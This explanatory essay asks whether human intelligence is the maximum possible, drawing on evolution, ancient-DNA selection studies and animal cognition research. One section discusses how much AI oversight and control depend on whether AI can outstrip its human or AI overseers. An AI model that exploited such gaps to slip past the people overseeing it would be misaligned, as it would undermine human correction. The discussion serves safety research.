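# Is Human Intelligence the Maximum? The Argument That the First General Intelligence Is Unlikely to Be the Best Possible

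## What does it mean to call human intelligence the maximum?

As far as anyone knows, humans can do more with their minds than any other creature on Earth. People disagree about whether anything could do better. Some hold that general intelligence can go no higher, so a machine might calculate faster or remember more but could not out-think the best human minds. Others reply that humans are only the first species able to start a technological civilisation, and that the first is unlikely to be the best possible. The idea of a ceiling is common enough that *Resources for Chapter 1*, the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists "Isn't there a practical ceiling on how smart something can get?" among the chapter's topics.

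Both answers concern *general intelligence*, the ability to learn and solve problems across many different domains, including new ones. A pocket calculator is better than any person at long division, and AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, is better at that task than the best scientists. Neither can do anything outside its narrow domain. People who think human intelligence is the maximum can accept that such machines outperform us at particular tasks, because a person can learn to cook, settle a quarrel, fly a plane and take up a science that did not exist when they were born. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can learn and perform almost any intellectual task that a human can.

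Not everyone accepts that humans are general in this sense. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) describes human intelligence as a collection of specialised capabilities shaped by constraints and selective pressures, and says there is no reason to treat human performance as the natural reference point for AI. If that is right, generality comes in degrees and humans have a limited amount of it. That would be evidence against humans having reached the maximum, but would not by itself show that anything else could surpass them. Another concern is that minds may not fit on a single scale. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of what might happen once machines become more intelligent than humans, starts by assuming that some measure assigns an intelligence value to any system, and admits that one might question this.

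### Three ceilings

Even when the meaning of "intelligence" is clear, "maximum" is ambiguous. It can mean the highest level reached so far, and it is hardly controversial that human intelligence is the maximum in that sense. The disputed claim is that human intelligence is a *ceiling*, a level that nothing can exceed. What "can" means in that claim depends on what sets the limit.

The *natural ceiling* is the highest level of intelligence that biological evolution can reach. The *practical ceiling* is the highest level that anyone could build with the money, energy, materials and know-how that people could bring together. The *physical ceiling* is the highest level that the laws of physics and computation allow. Neither evolution nor engineers can break physical law, so the natural and practical ceilings both lie at or below the physical one. The definitions don't determine whether the natural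 or the practical ceiling is higher.

Chess shows how a claim can be true of one ceiling and false of another. Players have an Elo rating, calculated from their results, and the gap *d* between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score per game as 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe, puts the highest human rating at 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, and the best chess program of 2024 at 3643. The gap of 761 points gives the program an expected score of 98.8%, though this figure is rough because the program earned its rating against other programs and Carlsen earned his against people. Suppose evolution could never produce a brain that plays much better than Carlsen. "Nothing can play chess much better than Carlsen" would then be true of the natural ceiling but false of the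 practical one, because people have already built something that does. The physical ceiling is different from both. It can be no higher than perfect play, but we cannot work out from a rating of 3643 how far off perfect play is.

Chess is a single skill, so the example doesn't settle anything about general intelligence. It does show that anyone who calls human intelligence the maximum has to specify which ceiling they mean. An argument about how much energy a brain can use applies to the natural ceiling but may not apply to the other two. Concluding from it that no machine will ever be smarter than us requires a further argument about what people can build.

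Hardly anyone in this debate denies that intelligence has physical limits. Chalmers grants that physics imposes them and adds that, on the face of it, human processing is unlikely to be anywhere near them, an impression he does not back with a calculation. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also hold that physics and the theory of computation would limit any superintelligence, and that even a machine far above the human level would not have to be omniscient or omnipotent. The disagreement is over where the limits are, and in particular whether any of them is at the human level.

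### Which humans?

The word "human" also needs to be defined. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The median person can't be the maximum, since half of humanity is above that level. The claim that human intelligence is the maximum therefore has to mean the intelligence of the best individuals, or of people working together.

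"The best person on record" can mean either the most capable all-round mind so far or the record-holder in each field, with Carlsen for chess and different people for proving theorems and negotiating treaties. No one holds every record, so a system that only equalled the record-holder in every field would be more capable overall than any human who has ever lived. From here on, *superhuman general intelligence* means ability above the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains, which is a somewhat higher standard.

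Humanity working together is a much higher bar. Genewein and colleagues adopt it for what they call artificial superintelligence, or ASI. At the least, an ASI would reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it would need perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the technology at 2010 because people can do more with better tools and textbooks, so the human level would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then giving it the task.

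Whether evidence shows that a machine has surpassed human intelligence depends on whether we compare it with the best individual or with many people working together. A program that proved theorems better than any living mathematician might still accomplish far less than the whole profession does in a decade.

### Faster, more numerous, or better

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a mind could exceed ours. A *speed superintelligence* can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to the EA Forum's summary of Bostrom in *Speed superintelligence*. A *collective superintelligence*, according to another EA Forum entry, is made up of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a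 human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains this qualitative difference as the ability to do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot.

The claim that human intelligence is the maximum most directly rules out quality superintelligence. It is compatible with much faster minds if speed and intelligence are independent, as Chalmers treats them. A human mind running at a thousand times its normal pace, with no other relevant change, would then be no more intelligent, however much it got done. The collective case is less clear. A research institute already solves problems that none of its members could solve alone, but it does not meet Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence, which requires something far beyond any existing system.

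### Possible, buildable, much smarter

Three claims often appear together in this debate: that something smarter than the best humans is possible, that people could build it, and that what they built would be *much* smarter.

The three claims fail under different conditions. If the physical ceiling is at the level of the best humans, all three are false. If only the practical ceiling is there, a smarter mind is possible but nobody will ever make one. If the practical ceiling is slightly above the best humans, people could build something smarter, but only slightly. So the other two claims could be false even if there is good evidence for the first.

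Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has a premise for each step: there will be AI, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to AI++. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of desire to go on, or deliberate prevention. Whether such machines are possible is a separate question from how soon they might be built. In 2010, Chalmers thought that human processing was probably well short of the physical limits, but he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

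The argument has the least support for any claim about how far the maximum lies above human intelligence. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least for large collectives of AI systems, but they leave open how far it could go given diminishing returns or hard limits on computing. Some writers also make a claim about speed. The philosopher David Thorstad describes the "singularity hypothesis" as the view that artificial agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the people who made them, and he calls its claims ambitious. A reader can doubt that whole hypothesis and still think that the best humans are far below the maximum.

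### Turing and Good

The question is about as old as the electronic computer. In *Can digital computers think?*, a talk broadcast on BBC radio on 15 May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing (1951) started from the fact that a digital computer with the right programme can imitate any other machine that takes in data and prints out results. If a brain is roughly that kind of machine, a suitable programme will make a computer behave like a brain. Turing acknowledged that nobody knew how to write such a programme. He also acknowledged assuming that calculation could in principle predict what a brain will do, and that the computer would have enough storage, which he guessed would require a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester Computer of the day.

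This only gets a machine level with a human. Near the end of *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing goes further and remarks that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do, and then where should we be?" He compares this with the prospect of being overtaken by the pig or the rat, a theoretical possibility that he calls "hardly controversial" and that nobody worries about because it would take several million years. He thought the machine, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next millennium. In the terms used above, the pig and the rat concern the natural ceiling, and the machine concerns the practical one. Turing took for granted that humans were not at the natural ceiling, and he suspected that they were not at the practical one either. His statement that "no such bounds can be set" is about which human characteristics a machine could imitate, not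 how intelligent a machine could become.

Later writers built on the definition in Irving John Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". To meet this definition, a machine must be much better than the best person at every intellectual activity. Good noted that designing machines is one of these activities. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

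The argument is conditional: it describes what would follow if someone built such a machine, and a person who thinks the practical ceiling is at the human level will deny that anyone could build one. According to its abstract, Good's paper approached the task of building one through a theory of how groups of brain cells might store meaning and memory. Academics paid it little attention, as Chalmers notes, and for decades the subject was discussed mostly in popular books, on internet forums and at privately organised workshops. One exception was *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), which argued that superhuman artificial intelligence should be expected within the first third of the twenty-first century.

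### What it changes for overseeing AI

Good called his machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control (quoted in Bostrom's book, in an extract on Bookmate). This condition is an early statement of what people now call the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what people intend. Much of the work on it relies on oversight, in which someone checks what a system does and corrects it. How well oversight can work depends a great deal on whether the system can become far more intelligent than whoever checks it.

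If human intelligence were a practical ceiling, a good enough team of experts could in principle follow anything an AI system did. Google DeepMind's safety plan instead makes a "no human ceiling" assumption, that AI will not stop advancing when it matches the most capable human at a given task. Part of the support is that its researchers looked for a principled argument to the contrary and found none, which they describe as "somewhat anecdotal" evidence. On this assumption, they expect that AI systems will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work of AI safety, since people alone could not keep up.

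Several research programmes start from the same expectation. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes their common aim as letting weaker systems oversee stronger ones. It studies a version in which a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one, and so on.

People may not be able to supervise AI systems indefinitely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that the thinking speed, expertise and reliability of human operators limit which systems people could control even in principle. It cites Ashby's Law, a principle from cybernetics (the study of control systems), which it interprets to mean that a controller needs at least as much expressivity as the thing it controls. Because speed is one of the limits, a human ceiling on the *quality* of thought would not be enough to make oversight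 safe. People could still fail to supervise a machine that reasoned no better than they do but did a year's worth of human reasoning in an afternoon.

If other AI systems do the checking, people still need to know whether those systems are aligned. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) identifies the unverified alignment of AI overseers as a core research gap. It also warns that developers could use the same oversight methods to push AI capabilities beyond what people can reliably monitor.

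## Why would the first general intelligence be unlikely to be the best possible?

One reason to doubt that human intelligence is the maximum is that humans were the first species on Earth to start a technological civilisation, and are still the only one. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom infers that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", a position we hold "because we got there first". Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes* lists the sentence under the book, and *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, paraphrases the same idea. One online collection of quotations instead credits the sentence to a Reddit question-and-answer session, *Science AMA series* (Bostrom, 2014), but also gives a page number, which suggests the source is a book.

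AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, calls humans "the first generally intelligent system that worked" and says there is no reason to expect them to be close to the most effective one.

Call the lowest level of ability at which a species can start a technological civilisation the *technological threshold*. The *first-species argument* is that the first species to cross this threshold is unlikely to stand at the ceiling. Set out in full, it goes roughly like this:

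1. Intelligence comes in degrees, and a species needs some minimum amount of it to start a technological civilisation.
2. Evolution raises intelligence slowly, while a species that has crossed the threshold transforms its world quickly.
3. So the first species to cross will still be only slightly above the threshold when it begins to wonder how intelligent it is.
4. Humans were the first species on Earth to cross.
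5. The ceiling is a long way above the threshold.
6. So humans are probably a long way below the ceiling.

Most of the disagreement is about premise 5. If starting a civilisation took nearly all the intelligence that is possible, humans would be both the first to do it and close to the maximum. Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay were in a similar position in 1953, when they became the first people known to have reached the top of Everest. Nobody has stood higher on a mountain since, because the summit they had to reach was also the highest point on Earth.

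The argument's supporters also have different ceilings in mind. Bostrom's sentence is about biological species, so it concerns the natural ceiling. AISafety.info discusses what engineers could build, which is the practical ceiling. The 2018 Technically Exists blog post *How intelligent are we?* concludes that humans are far below the physical ceiling. Supporters also give quite different reasons: that it would be a coincidence if humans were at the maximum, that humans have had too little time to reach it, and that evolution was never a process for maximising intelligence.

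### Would it be a coincidence?

Humans occupy one small part of the wide range of animal intelligence, and it would be odd if that part happened to be the top of what is possible. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) describes human intelligence as a point on a spectrum that runs from cockroach through mouse to human, and adds that Copernicus and Darwin should have taught us not to think of ourselves as special. He is arguing against the idea that the human level is a tipping point after which machine intelligence runs away, but his remark also counts against treating the human level as a ceiling.

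Humans are not a random draw from the whole range of intelligence, because only a species above some threshold of ability can ask whether it is the most intelligent possible. The chance that such a species is near the ceiling therefore depends on the width of the range above the threshold, not the range below it. Suppose the ceiling is at 100 on some scale and the threshold is at 20. A species placed at random between them would have a 5% chance of being in the top four points. If the threshold is at 96, every species able to ask the question is in the top four points, so it would be no coincidence for humans to be there.

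So the appeal to coincidence works only for someone who already accepts premise 5.

### A slow climb and a fast civilisation

The argument from timing is that a young civilisation has roughly the minimum intelligence needed to start one, and it doesn't depend on a random draw. Technically Exists estimates that the brains of rat-like animals took about 50 million years to become chimpanzee brains, and that chimp-like brains then took only about 5 million years, with minor changes in structure, to become human ones. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago. If less intelligence had been enough for civilisation, our ancestors would have started one earlier, and their descendants would now be considering this question with less intelligence than we have.

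A simplified calculation estimates how far above the threshold people are today. Call the difference in intelligence between humans and our last common ancestor with chimpanzees one *ape–human difference*, and suppose it built up at a steady rate over 6 million years. If our species crossed the threshold when it began to farm, 10,000 years ago, people today are 10,000/6,000,000, or about 0.17%, of an ape–human difference above it. If the first *Homo sapiens*, about 300,000 years ago, had only just crossed it, the figure is 5%.

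Evolution was surely not that steady. If the whole difference arose in the last 2 million years, the two figures become 0.5% and 15%, which still puts humans fairly near the threshold.

To estimate the chance that humans have already reached the ceiling on intelligence, we need an assumption about where that ceiling might be. Suppose that humans crossed the threshold of general intelligence 300,000 years ago and have improved steadily since, by 5% of the difference between apes and humans, unless they hit the ceiling first. If the ceiling was equally likely to lie anywhere within one ape–human difference above the threshold, there is a 5% chance that humans have reached it. If it was equally likely to lie anywhere within ten such differences, the chance is 0.5%. Other assumptions give very different answers.

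| Where the natural ceiling might be, measured up from the threshold | Chance that humans have already reached it |
|---|---|
| Anywhere within ten ape–human differences | 0.5% |
| Anywhere within one ape–human difference | 5% |
| Between a hundredth of a difference and ten differences, with each tenfold step equally likely | 23% |
| Anywhere within a tenth of an ape–human difference | 50% |

The amount of climbing is the same in every row, so the differences in the results come from the assumed spread of possible ceilings. Someone who thinks the ceiling could be almost anywhere will find it very unlikely that humans are at it, but someone who suspects it is close to the threshold will not. The dates of human evolution support steps 2 and 3 of the argument but have no bearing on premise 5, so they should not change the second person's mind.

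### Evolution selected for offspring

Natural selection favours greater intelligence only when it leaves an animal with more surviving offspring overall. Let *B*(*i*) be the number of surviving offspring an animal gains from a level of intelligence *i*, and *C*(*i*) the number it loses by having to grow and feed the brain. Selection increases intelligence as long as a little more of it adds more to *B* than to *C*, and stops where the two slopes are equal, *B*′(*i*) = *C*′(*i*). A species at that level has reached a *fitness plateau*, where more intelligence is still possible but would not increase the overall number of surviving offspring.

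Where the plateau lies depends on the animal's circumstances. An ape's brain runs on food and evolved to serve reproduction, while a company's machine runs on electricity and serves other goals, so it would be surprising if both stopped at the same level of intelligence. AISafety.info adds that evolution cannot plan ahead and works under constraints that engineers don't face, such as the need for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal.

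However, evolution does sometimes reach a physical limit. Rod cells in the human eye can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. So the fact that evolution wasn't aiming at a maximum can't be a complete reason for thinking that it fell short. The case that it fell short on intelligence is stronger because selection has worked on eyes for about 500 million years, but on anything resembling human intelligence for a few million at most.

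Of the three reasons, this one is the most relevant to machines, because it explains why the practical limit on intelligence could be higher than where evolution stopped. But it doesn't show that the limit is much higher.

### Could the ceiling be just above us?

Walsh expects the physical limits on an electronic machine to be much higher than the biological and chemical limits of our brains, but he thinks there may also be limits that emerge from complexity itself. His example is Dunbar's number, an observed correlation between primates' brain size and group size, which suggests that people can maintain between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Intelligence may have similar limits. Walsh sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is at or close to them, but "equally, there's little reason" why they should lie far beyond it.

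Reviewers and researchers commonly make only the first half of this point. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, a review of Bostrom's book, says that no discernible principle would prevent an AI from being more intelligent than any person alive. That may well be right, but even if we know of no barrier at the human level, there could be one slightly above it.

Walsh's reply weakens some claims more than others. If we don't know where the ceiling on intelligence is, most of the places it could be are above us, and only a few are exactly at our level. Our ignorance therefore gives some support to the claim that something smarter than us is possible, but much less to the claim that something *much* smarter is. Walsh accepted the weaker claim in 2016, when he expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years and doubted only that its intelligence would then grow exponentially.

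According to Brundage, Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in making the stronger claim that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. The first-species argument can't support this claim on its own. Bostrom supports it mainly with a separate argument about digital minds, which people could copy, edit and give more memory and processing power.

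There is at least one positive reason to expect the ceiling to be near. Brundage quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suggested in 2015 that AI might one day face "a kind of wall" because the complexity of problems grows exponentially, and that human intelligence may face it too. This could explain why whales and elephants, which have bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent. If Bengio was right, we might get computers that are as smart as humans and have quicker access to more knowledge, but no superintelligence. He stressed that nobody could offer more than informed guesses about this.

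His suggestion gives some reason to favour the lower rows of the table, but exponential difficulty alone would not set a limit at the human level. Suppose each further step in ability takes ten times the computing resources of the last. A machine with a thousand times the resources of a human brain would then get three steps further than we did, so the best humans would not be the maximum. They would be the maximum only if the resources needed for another step became prohibitive just where human brains happened to stop.

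### The long wait before farming

The argument from timing depends on civilisation having come soon after the threshold. But *Homo sapiens* lived for roughly 290,000 of its 300,000 years without farming. *How minimal is our intelligence?*, an essay on the origins of civilisation, discusses how much the date depended on our species' intelligence and how much on other factors.

Factors other than intelligence clearly affected when farming began. It began separately in the Middle East, Mexico and several other places within a few thousand years, mostly after the last ice age. These populations' common ancestors probably already had the necessary ability tens of thousands of years earlier but lacked something else, such as a stable climate. The less plausible alternative is that each population evolved the ability on its own at about the same time.

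If so, humans were above the threshold long before civilisation started. They would have had time to get smarter, and if they didn't, something stopped them. It could have been a fitness plateau or a natural ceiling. If it was a ceiling, the first-species argument would be wrong about us even though we were first.

A less worrying explanation is that the threshold may not be sharp. Inventions build on earlier inventions, so a species that is barely clever enough will make the first few very slowly and may wait a long time for enough to accumulate. A much cleverer species would have waited less. The same essay reports a similar suggestion by the writer Gwern that it is unsurprising that we find civilisation's problems hard, because if we could solve them easily we would probably have developed civilisation sooner. On this view, the long wait is a sign that humans were near the threshold.

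Genetic evidence on whether human intelligence stopped rising is thin. *Enrichment of genetic markers of recent human evolution* (2018) found weak statistical support for the idea that part of our higher cognitive ability arose after our lineage split from the Neanderthals'. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* (2022) used ancient DNA and found that genetic variants linked to cognition stagnated or slightly declined between the Early Upper Palaeolithic, over 30,000 years ago, and the arrival of farming. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution*, the Harvard geneticist David Reich describes the mainstream view that the ancestral population may have reached some kind of optimum a few hundred thousand years ago, with little directional change afterwards.

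The evidence of an optimum fits a fitness plateau, but it fits a natural ceiling equally well. If circumstances change so that higher intelligence improves fitness, intelligence should start rising again from a plateau, but it could not rise past a natural ceiling. Farming and cities changed human circumstances a great deal, so the last 10,000 years are a partial test of which explanation is right.

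### Does selection for intelligence end when culture begins?

The writer James Miles argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024) that selection for intelligence ended when human culture began, and that humans are therefore the most intelligent beings nature can ever produce, on any planet.

Miles starts with a puzzle that troubled Darwin and his contemporaries. Humans are cleverer, kinder and better at cooperating in large groups than natural selection would lead us to expect. Miles thinks these three oddities have one explanation. Among mammals, he says, cleverer species tend to live in smaller groups. Wildebeest move in herds of tens of thousands, but they don't have to work together to eat grass. Baboons usually live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, and chimpanzees and bonobos rarely in groups of more than a hundred. Cleverer primates are better at cheating one another,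 and small groups give cheats fewer opportunities. The need to keep groups stable therefore limits animal intelligence, and Miles calls this limit Ceiling 1.

High intelligence needs large groups, because it depends on a complex division of labour and on learning passed down through language and writing. Ants and termites form large groups in another way, by breeding close relatives with fixed roles, which leaves little room for flexible minds. Even naked mole-rats, whose colonies have an average relatedness of 0.81, reach only about 300 members, and the queen usually attacks and kills her rivals. Miles concludes that no gradual path leads from ape intelligence to ours. He follows the biologist John Maynard Smith, who counted human language as one of eight major transitions in four billion years of evolution.

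Then comes the step that matters here. Once brains were complex enough for shared concepts, culture rather than kinship held groups together, and they could grow to thousands or millions. Miles says that natural selection then had nothing left to operate on, so nothing pushed people to become any smarter. This is Ceiling 2. Any extraterrestrials would have stopped at the same point, so they might have better technology than ours but would have an average IQ of about 100. (Test designers set the human average at 100, so this just means that they would be about as intelligent as we are.)

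Unlike most people who call humans the maximum, Miles offers a mechanism, but the rise of culture doesn't imply the end of selection. Selection acts whenever inherited differences affect how many surviving children people have, whatever holds their groups together. Culture can even create selection. The New York Times (2026) reports that after people domesticated cattle and began to drink milk, a mutation spread that let adults digest it. The remaining question is whether anything similar happened to intelligence.

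### Selection in the last 10,000 years

*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study relevant to this question. The team analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the last 18,000 years. Migration is the main difficulty in detecting selection, because when one population replaces another, thousands of genetic variants become more or less common at once, even if none of them is useful. The team therefore looked for variants whose frequency moved in the same direction at many times and places, by more than people's ancestry could explain. They found 479 places in the genome with a better than 99% probability of selection, while no earlier ancient-DNA study had found more than 21.

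They also examined traits that depend on very many genes. Other researchers had already compared the DNA of many living people with measurements such as their intelligence test results, and had estimated the small effect of each genetic variant. Adding up these effects for one person gives a *polygenic score*, a rough genetic prediction of that person's result. The team calculated how these scores changed over time.

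The score for intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years, with a standard error of 0.12. (A standard deviation measures how widely people today differ from one another.) The score for years of schooling rose by 0.63. According to Akbari and colleagues, selection before about 2,000 years ago accounts for most of both increases, and the trend since then is close to zero. Reich, a coauthor of the study, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that selection on the intelligence-test score was strongest between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, at about two standard deviations per 10,000 years.

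This appears to contradict Miles, because selection was still favouring whatever these variants do when farming, writing and cities already existed. It also looks more like a species leaving a fitness plateau than one stuck at a natural limit.

Some of the good reasons for caution come from the study itself. No intelligence test scores exist from the Bronze Age. The variants that predict higher scores today also predict less body fat, and selection may have been acting on body fat or another trait. Reich suggests that the underlying trait could be a tendency to plan or to defer gratification, though he admits he is "just waving my hands". The team found no sign of selection on variants linked to brain volume.

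Claims of this kind have been wrong before. *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* recounts how researchers believed that selection had acted on height across European populations, until work published in 2019 showed that differences in ancestry explained all or nearly all of the evidence. Akbari and colleagues checked their own correction for ancestry on height, and it removed an enormous trend. The schooling result, by contrast, remained when they replaced the European estimates of each variant's effect with East Asian ones, which a quirk of European ancestry could not explain.

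Not all geneticists are persuaded. Iain Mathieson, who led an earlier study with Reich, told The New York Times that he was "less convinced by the evidence for polygenic selection" than by the 479 individual variants. Sasha Gusev, who doubts the statistical methods, said that the findings "still require a leap of faith". *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* (2026) does report a similar rise in a general-cognition score among 3,244 ancient West Eurasians. A score for language ability, built from fast-evolving stretches of DNA, stayed flat. The two studies probably use many of the same remains, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

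If the rise is real, it is also a problem for the calculation above. At 0.74 standard deviations every 10,000 years, 6 million years would add up to 444 standard deviations, which is absurd. So selection on these variants must have been much faster in the last 10,000 years than it usually was, and the assumption of a steady climb is wrong. Since farming began, people may have moved further from the threshold than 0.17% of the ape–human difference. We can't say how much further, because nobody knows how many standard deviations separate a human from an ape.

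Miles could reply that selection did fade, only later than he thought, and the flat trend of the last 2,000 years fits that. But selection was still acting in Iceland over the last century, when it lowered the score for years of schooling. Reich tentatively suggests that the variants are connected with having children later, and so with having fewer of them. The score rose, levelled off and then fell, depending on what left more descendants at the time. We would expect that pattern if a trait is limited by how much it helps people reproduce. The evidence that the trait is intelligence remains weak, so I would put more weight on the milk example than on these scores as evidence against Miles's general claim.

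### Where Miles's argument would leave us

Even if Miles is right that selection for intelligence ends as soon as culture begins, a species would stay at whatever level first made culture possible. That describes a species just above the technological threshold well, and it is close to what Bostrom says about us. They disagree only about whether evolution could produce a smarter species, which Bostrom's sentence implies is possible and Miles rejects because he thinks every species stops where we did.

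Evolution would stop improving intelligence because natural selection for it would stop. Miles gives no reason to think that a better brain could not work or would not benefit its owner. His Ceiling 2 is a natural ceiling very close to the threshold, and it has no bearing on the physical ceiling. It also does not limit the practical ceiling, because engineers who want a more capable machine can keep selecting for capability long after natural selection has stopped.

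He claims more than this in his title and some of his sentences. He writes that intellects much higher than ours "cannot exist in this universe", although his argument is only about intellects that evolve. He does not say that artificial intelligence must stop at our level, and he describes the field's goal as AI that is "human-level (and beyond)". He worries that a machine developed by imitating biology would probably miss the unlikely transition that, in his view, made humans compassionate.

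## Were humans the first, if other animals reason, use tools and communicate?

Supporters of the first-species argument don't always agree on what humans were the first to do. AISafety.info calls us the first generally intelligent system that worked, while Bostrom says only that we were the first to start a technological civilisation. Nobody disputes Bostrom's version, but the other is open to the objection that if chimpanzees or crows already have general intelligence, humans were not the first to have it. An argument about the first general intelligence would then not be about us.

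Whether the objection works depends on what animals can do and on what should count as general intelligence. An animal that does one clever thing may be no more general than a pocket calculator, so it matters how far each ability below extends beyond the task in the experiment.

### Chimpanzees that change their minds

A rational person gives up a belief when stronger evidence contradicts it, and keeps it when the new evidence is weaker. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) tested whether chimpanzees do the same. At a sanctuary in Uganda, the researchers hid a piece of apple in one of several boxes and gave each chimpanzee a clue. Seeing the apple was strong evidence, and hearing a rattle or seeing a few crumbs was weak evidence. The chimpanzee chose a box, got a second clue that favoured another box, and could then choose again.

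*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, describes two experiments with 15 chimpanzees. The chimpanzees tended to keep their first choice when the strong clue came first and to switch when the weak clue came first. In both experiments, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

A chimpanzee could produce this result by always trusting its eyes over its ears, without weighing the evidence. The later experiments, which ScienceAlert describes, make that explanation harder to believe. In one, the researchers either rattled the same piece of food twice or let the chimpanzee hear a second piece drop into the box. Both clues were sounds, but only the second piece gave new information, and the chimpanzees tended to follow it.

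In the hardest experiment, the researchers undermined an earlier clue. A chimpanzee heard a rattle and chose that box, and the experimenter then took out a stone. The stone explains the noise, so the chimpanzee no longer has a reason to expect an apple there. In the version that *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* describes, the experimenter sometimes took out a leaf instead. A leaf can't rattle, so the apple might still be there. The 22 chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often after the stone than after the leaf. They saw an object other than the apple come out of the box in both cases, so that can't explain the difference.

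Press reports disagree about how reliable the chimpanzees were. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* says they "almost always" chose as a rational model predicts. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can’t We?* (2025) reports that rational choices were two or three times as common as the others, so a quarter to a third of the choices were not rational, though that is still far from guessing.

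Other experiments support the same conclusion. Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees swap their chosen cup for a smaller, certain reward. They accepted the swap more often when they had not seen which cup the food went into, as if they knew they were guessing. They also changed their choice sensibly after learning what was in the other cup. The evidence is weaker when another chimpanzee is involved. In the newest experiment in the 2026 abstract, chimpanzees changed their minds more often when they had no evidence themselves and a competitor did, but the result was only just significant (*p* = 0.043).

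These experiments all involved food in containers. They show that chimpanzees can reason about evidence, but not how many subjects they can reason about. Schleihauf told ScienceAlert that there are "still vast differences between us". She suggests that people sharpen their beliefs by giving one another reasons and asking for them, which no chimpanzee in these experiments did.

### Crows that build tools and ravens that plan

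New Caledonian crows use sticks as tools in the wild. Von Bayern, Danel and colleagues gave eight of them a new task in *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows* (2018). Food lay inside a transparent box, and every stick within reach was too short to push it out, but some of the sticks were hollow and the others could fit inside them.

Without any demonstration, four of the eight crows joined two pieces into a longer pole after handling the parts for four to six minutes, then took it to the box and used it. All four made poles again when the researchers replaced the syringe parts with drinking straws. They were also more likely to build a pole immediately when they needed one, doing so in 79% of trials with the food far away and 29% of trials when a short piece would reach. This difference was statistically significant for two of the four birds. One crow, Mango, later made tools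 from three and four pieces when two were not enough. Von Bayern and colleagues knew of no other non-human animal that had done this.

The crows were doing more than repeating a trick that had earned them food. But von Bayern and colleagues say that the mental processes involved are still unclear, and that there is no reason to assume they are the same in birds and apes. The crows' species also has an inborn tendency to poke sticks into holes.

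Ravens have no such tendency, so a raven that prepares for a task with a tool is better evidence of a general ability. Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, taught ravens to open a box by dropping in a stone, and to trade a token to a person for food. Later, in a different place and without the box or the person present, the birds chose one item from a tray that held the useful item, a stone or a token, among useless objects. In some trials the tray also held a small treat that the bird could have immediately. The table gives the share of trials in which the birds chose the useful item, calculated from the counts for each bird.

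| Wait before the bird could use the item | Treat on the tray? | Chose the stone | Chose the token | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 89% | 99% | 25% |
| 17 hours | No | 94% | 100% | 25% |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 74% | 73% | 20% |
| Almost none | Yes | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Only five ravens took part, three or four in each test. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that ravens plan as well as apes do, and that planning evolved separately in the two groups, whose last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago.

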